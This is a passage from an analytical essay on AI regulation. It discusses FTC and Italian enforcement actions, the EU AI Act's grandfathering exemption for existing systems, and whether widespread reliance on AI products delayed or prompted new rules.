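Authorities can sometimes act under existing law. Italy's data protection regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, because of doubts about how OpenAI handled personal data and checked users' ages. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it about four weeks later after making changes. The restriction came more than two years before the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply.

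In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the case and stop making such claims without evidence.

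Evolv sells security scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects, and hundreds of American schools have used them. In October 2022, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. When the school made the scanner more sensitive, about half of its alarms were false. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what the scanners could do. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims and gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts.

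Both cases punished the sale of an unverified product, a problem close to the one new AI laws are meant to solve. The right to cancel also addressed dependence, because without it a school locked into a contract could not act on what it had learned about the product. But the FTC acted 25 months after the stabbing, so enforcement under older laws can also be slow.

These laws also depend on what a seller claims. The FTC has less to disprove when a company promises little, so OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis would make a similar case harder. Decisions under general law can change with the government. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews.

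### The exemption for systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act provides the best evidence that early use weakens later rules. Lawmakers often give existing products more time to comply, and the amended Act does so in several ways.

| Product already on the market | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, released before August 2026 | Must mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
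| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems released before the high-risk rules apply | Exempt until their design changes significantly |

The last row has no deadline. If a company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027, the Omnibus lets it keep selling that design to new customers without certification, unless it changes the design significantly. A competitor that brings an identical program to market in January 2028 must meet every requirement. The postponement also enlarged the exempt group by adding stand-alone systems that go on sale between August 2026 and December 2027. The Act's bans still apply to all these exempt systems.

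Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act treats this as equivalent to a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines that as a change that the maker's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, in which case regulators will have to decide without one what its maker had foreseen.

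Software that changes often will probably lose its exemption soon. A company that revised its product the way Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 would struggle to argue that the design was the same. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to leave a mediocre system alone, since a better version might have to go through certification.

The exemption does let early products limit a later rule, but it depends on sale, not reliance. One copy sold before the deadline is enough, so a program with a single customer gets the same protection as one that a thousand employers can no longer work without. If lawmakers had been responding to dependence, they would have had more reason to tie the exemption to the number of users or the cost of withdrawal. According to the preamble, the exemption is meant to give companies time and make the rules clear.

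Public authorities may be the exception. Their suppliers get until 2030, 32 months longer than suppliers of new stand-alone systems, and agencies find it slow and expensive to replace software. But unlike private buyers, they face a firm date. Lawmakers gave citizens dealing with the state more protection than applicants to private employers, so the rule is a compromise between agencies' dependence on existing software and the risk to the public.

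### Whether reliance delayed the rules

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, when hundreds of millions of people used chatbots. Its high-risk rules, which cover many specialised programs with far fewer users, will apply at least 28 months later. This is the opposite of the order one would expect if widespread reliance delayed regulation, but the difficulty of the rules explains the order better than the number of users does. Most of the duties on general-purpose models are to document and disclose, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance, whereas high-risk systems need testing against standards that were not ready.

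The Omnibus supports the same conclusion. Its stated reasons for delay, a lack of standards and authorities, would have applied even if hardly anyone had bought a high-risk system. Businesses on both sides of the Atlantic had lobbied for postponement, so the stated reasons may not be the only ones. But the shortage of standards and authorities is documented, and companies that had not yet launched a product had as much reason to want more time as those with existing customers.

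Reliance has also prompted rules. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, and its preamble cites the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under an older law into the social network X, after manipulated sexual images made with its chatbot Grok appeared there. The new ban applied from 2 December, less than 11 months later. In the federal table, the only AI-related law that Congress passed also concerns intimate images. In these cases the harm was easy to see, the victims were identifiable and few people defended it. A hiring program that wrongly rejects people creates no such pressure for rules, however many employers use it.

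Governments' economic dependence on the AI industry has probably slowed some rules. According to AP, Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and a driver of the stock market, and resists anything that might hinder it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the most capable models, partly to protect European start-ups. In both cases governments were worried about investment and national champions, not users' dependence on chatbots. Collingridge's dilemma can be stretched to cover this, but the remedy would be different, because making a product easy to withdraw would not reduce a government's interest in the industry's growth.

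A rule that closely follows an event is not necessarily a response to it. The Council adopted its first position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but negotiators had been working on its provisions on general-purpose AI for about a year. ChatGPT's influence is much clearer in the Parliament's version of June 2023, which added duties for generative AI systems. Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, but Obernolte had already introduced a bill on the subject in June.

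The dates also do not show what would have happened without ChatGPT. It may have slowed the AI Act by forcing legislators to write new rules during negotiations, and it may also have drawn enough public attention to get the Act passed. The dates in the table are consistent with either effect. Separating the two would require interviews with the negotiators, or a comparison of similar products that spread at different speeds under the same legislature.

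The December 2027 deadline will provide some evidence of whether companies sell systems early to avoid the rules. If many of them bring high-risk systems to market just before the deadline and then stop changing them, the exemption will have encouraged early release. This may be hard to detect, because private companies don't have to register systems while they are exempt, so regulators may have no list of them.
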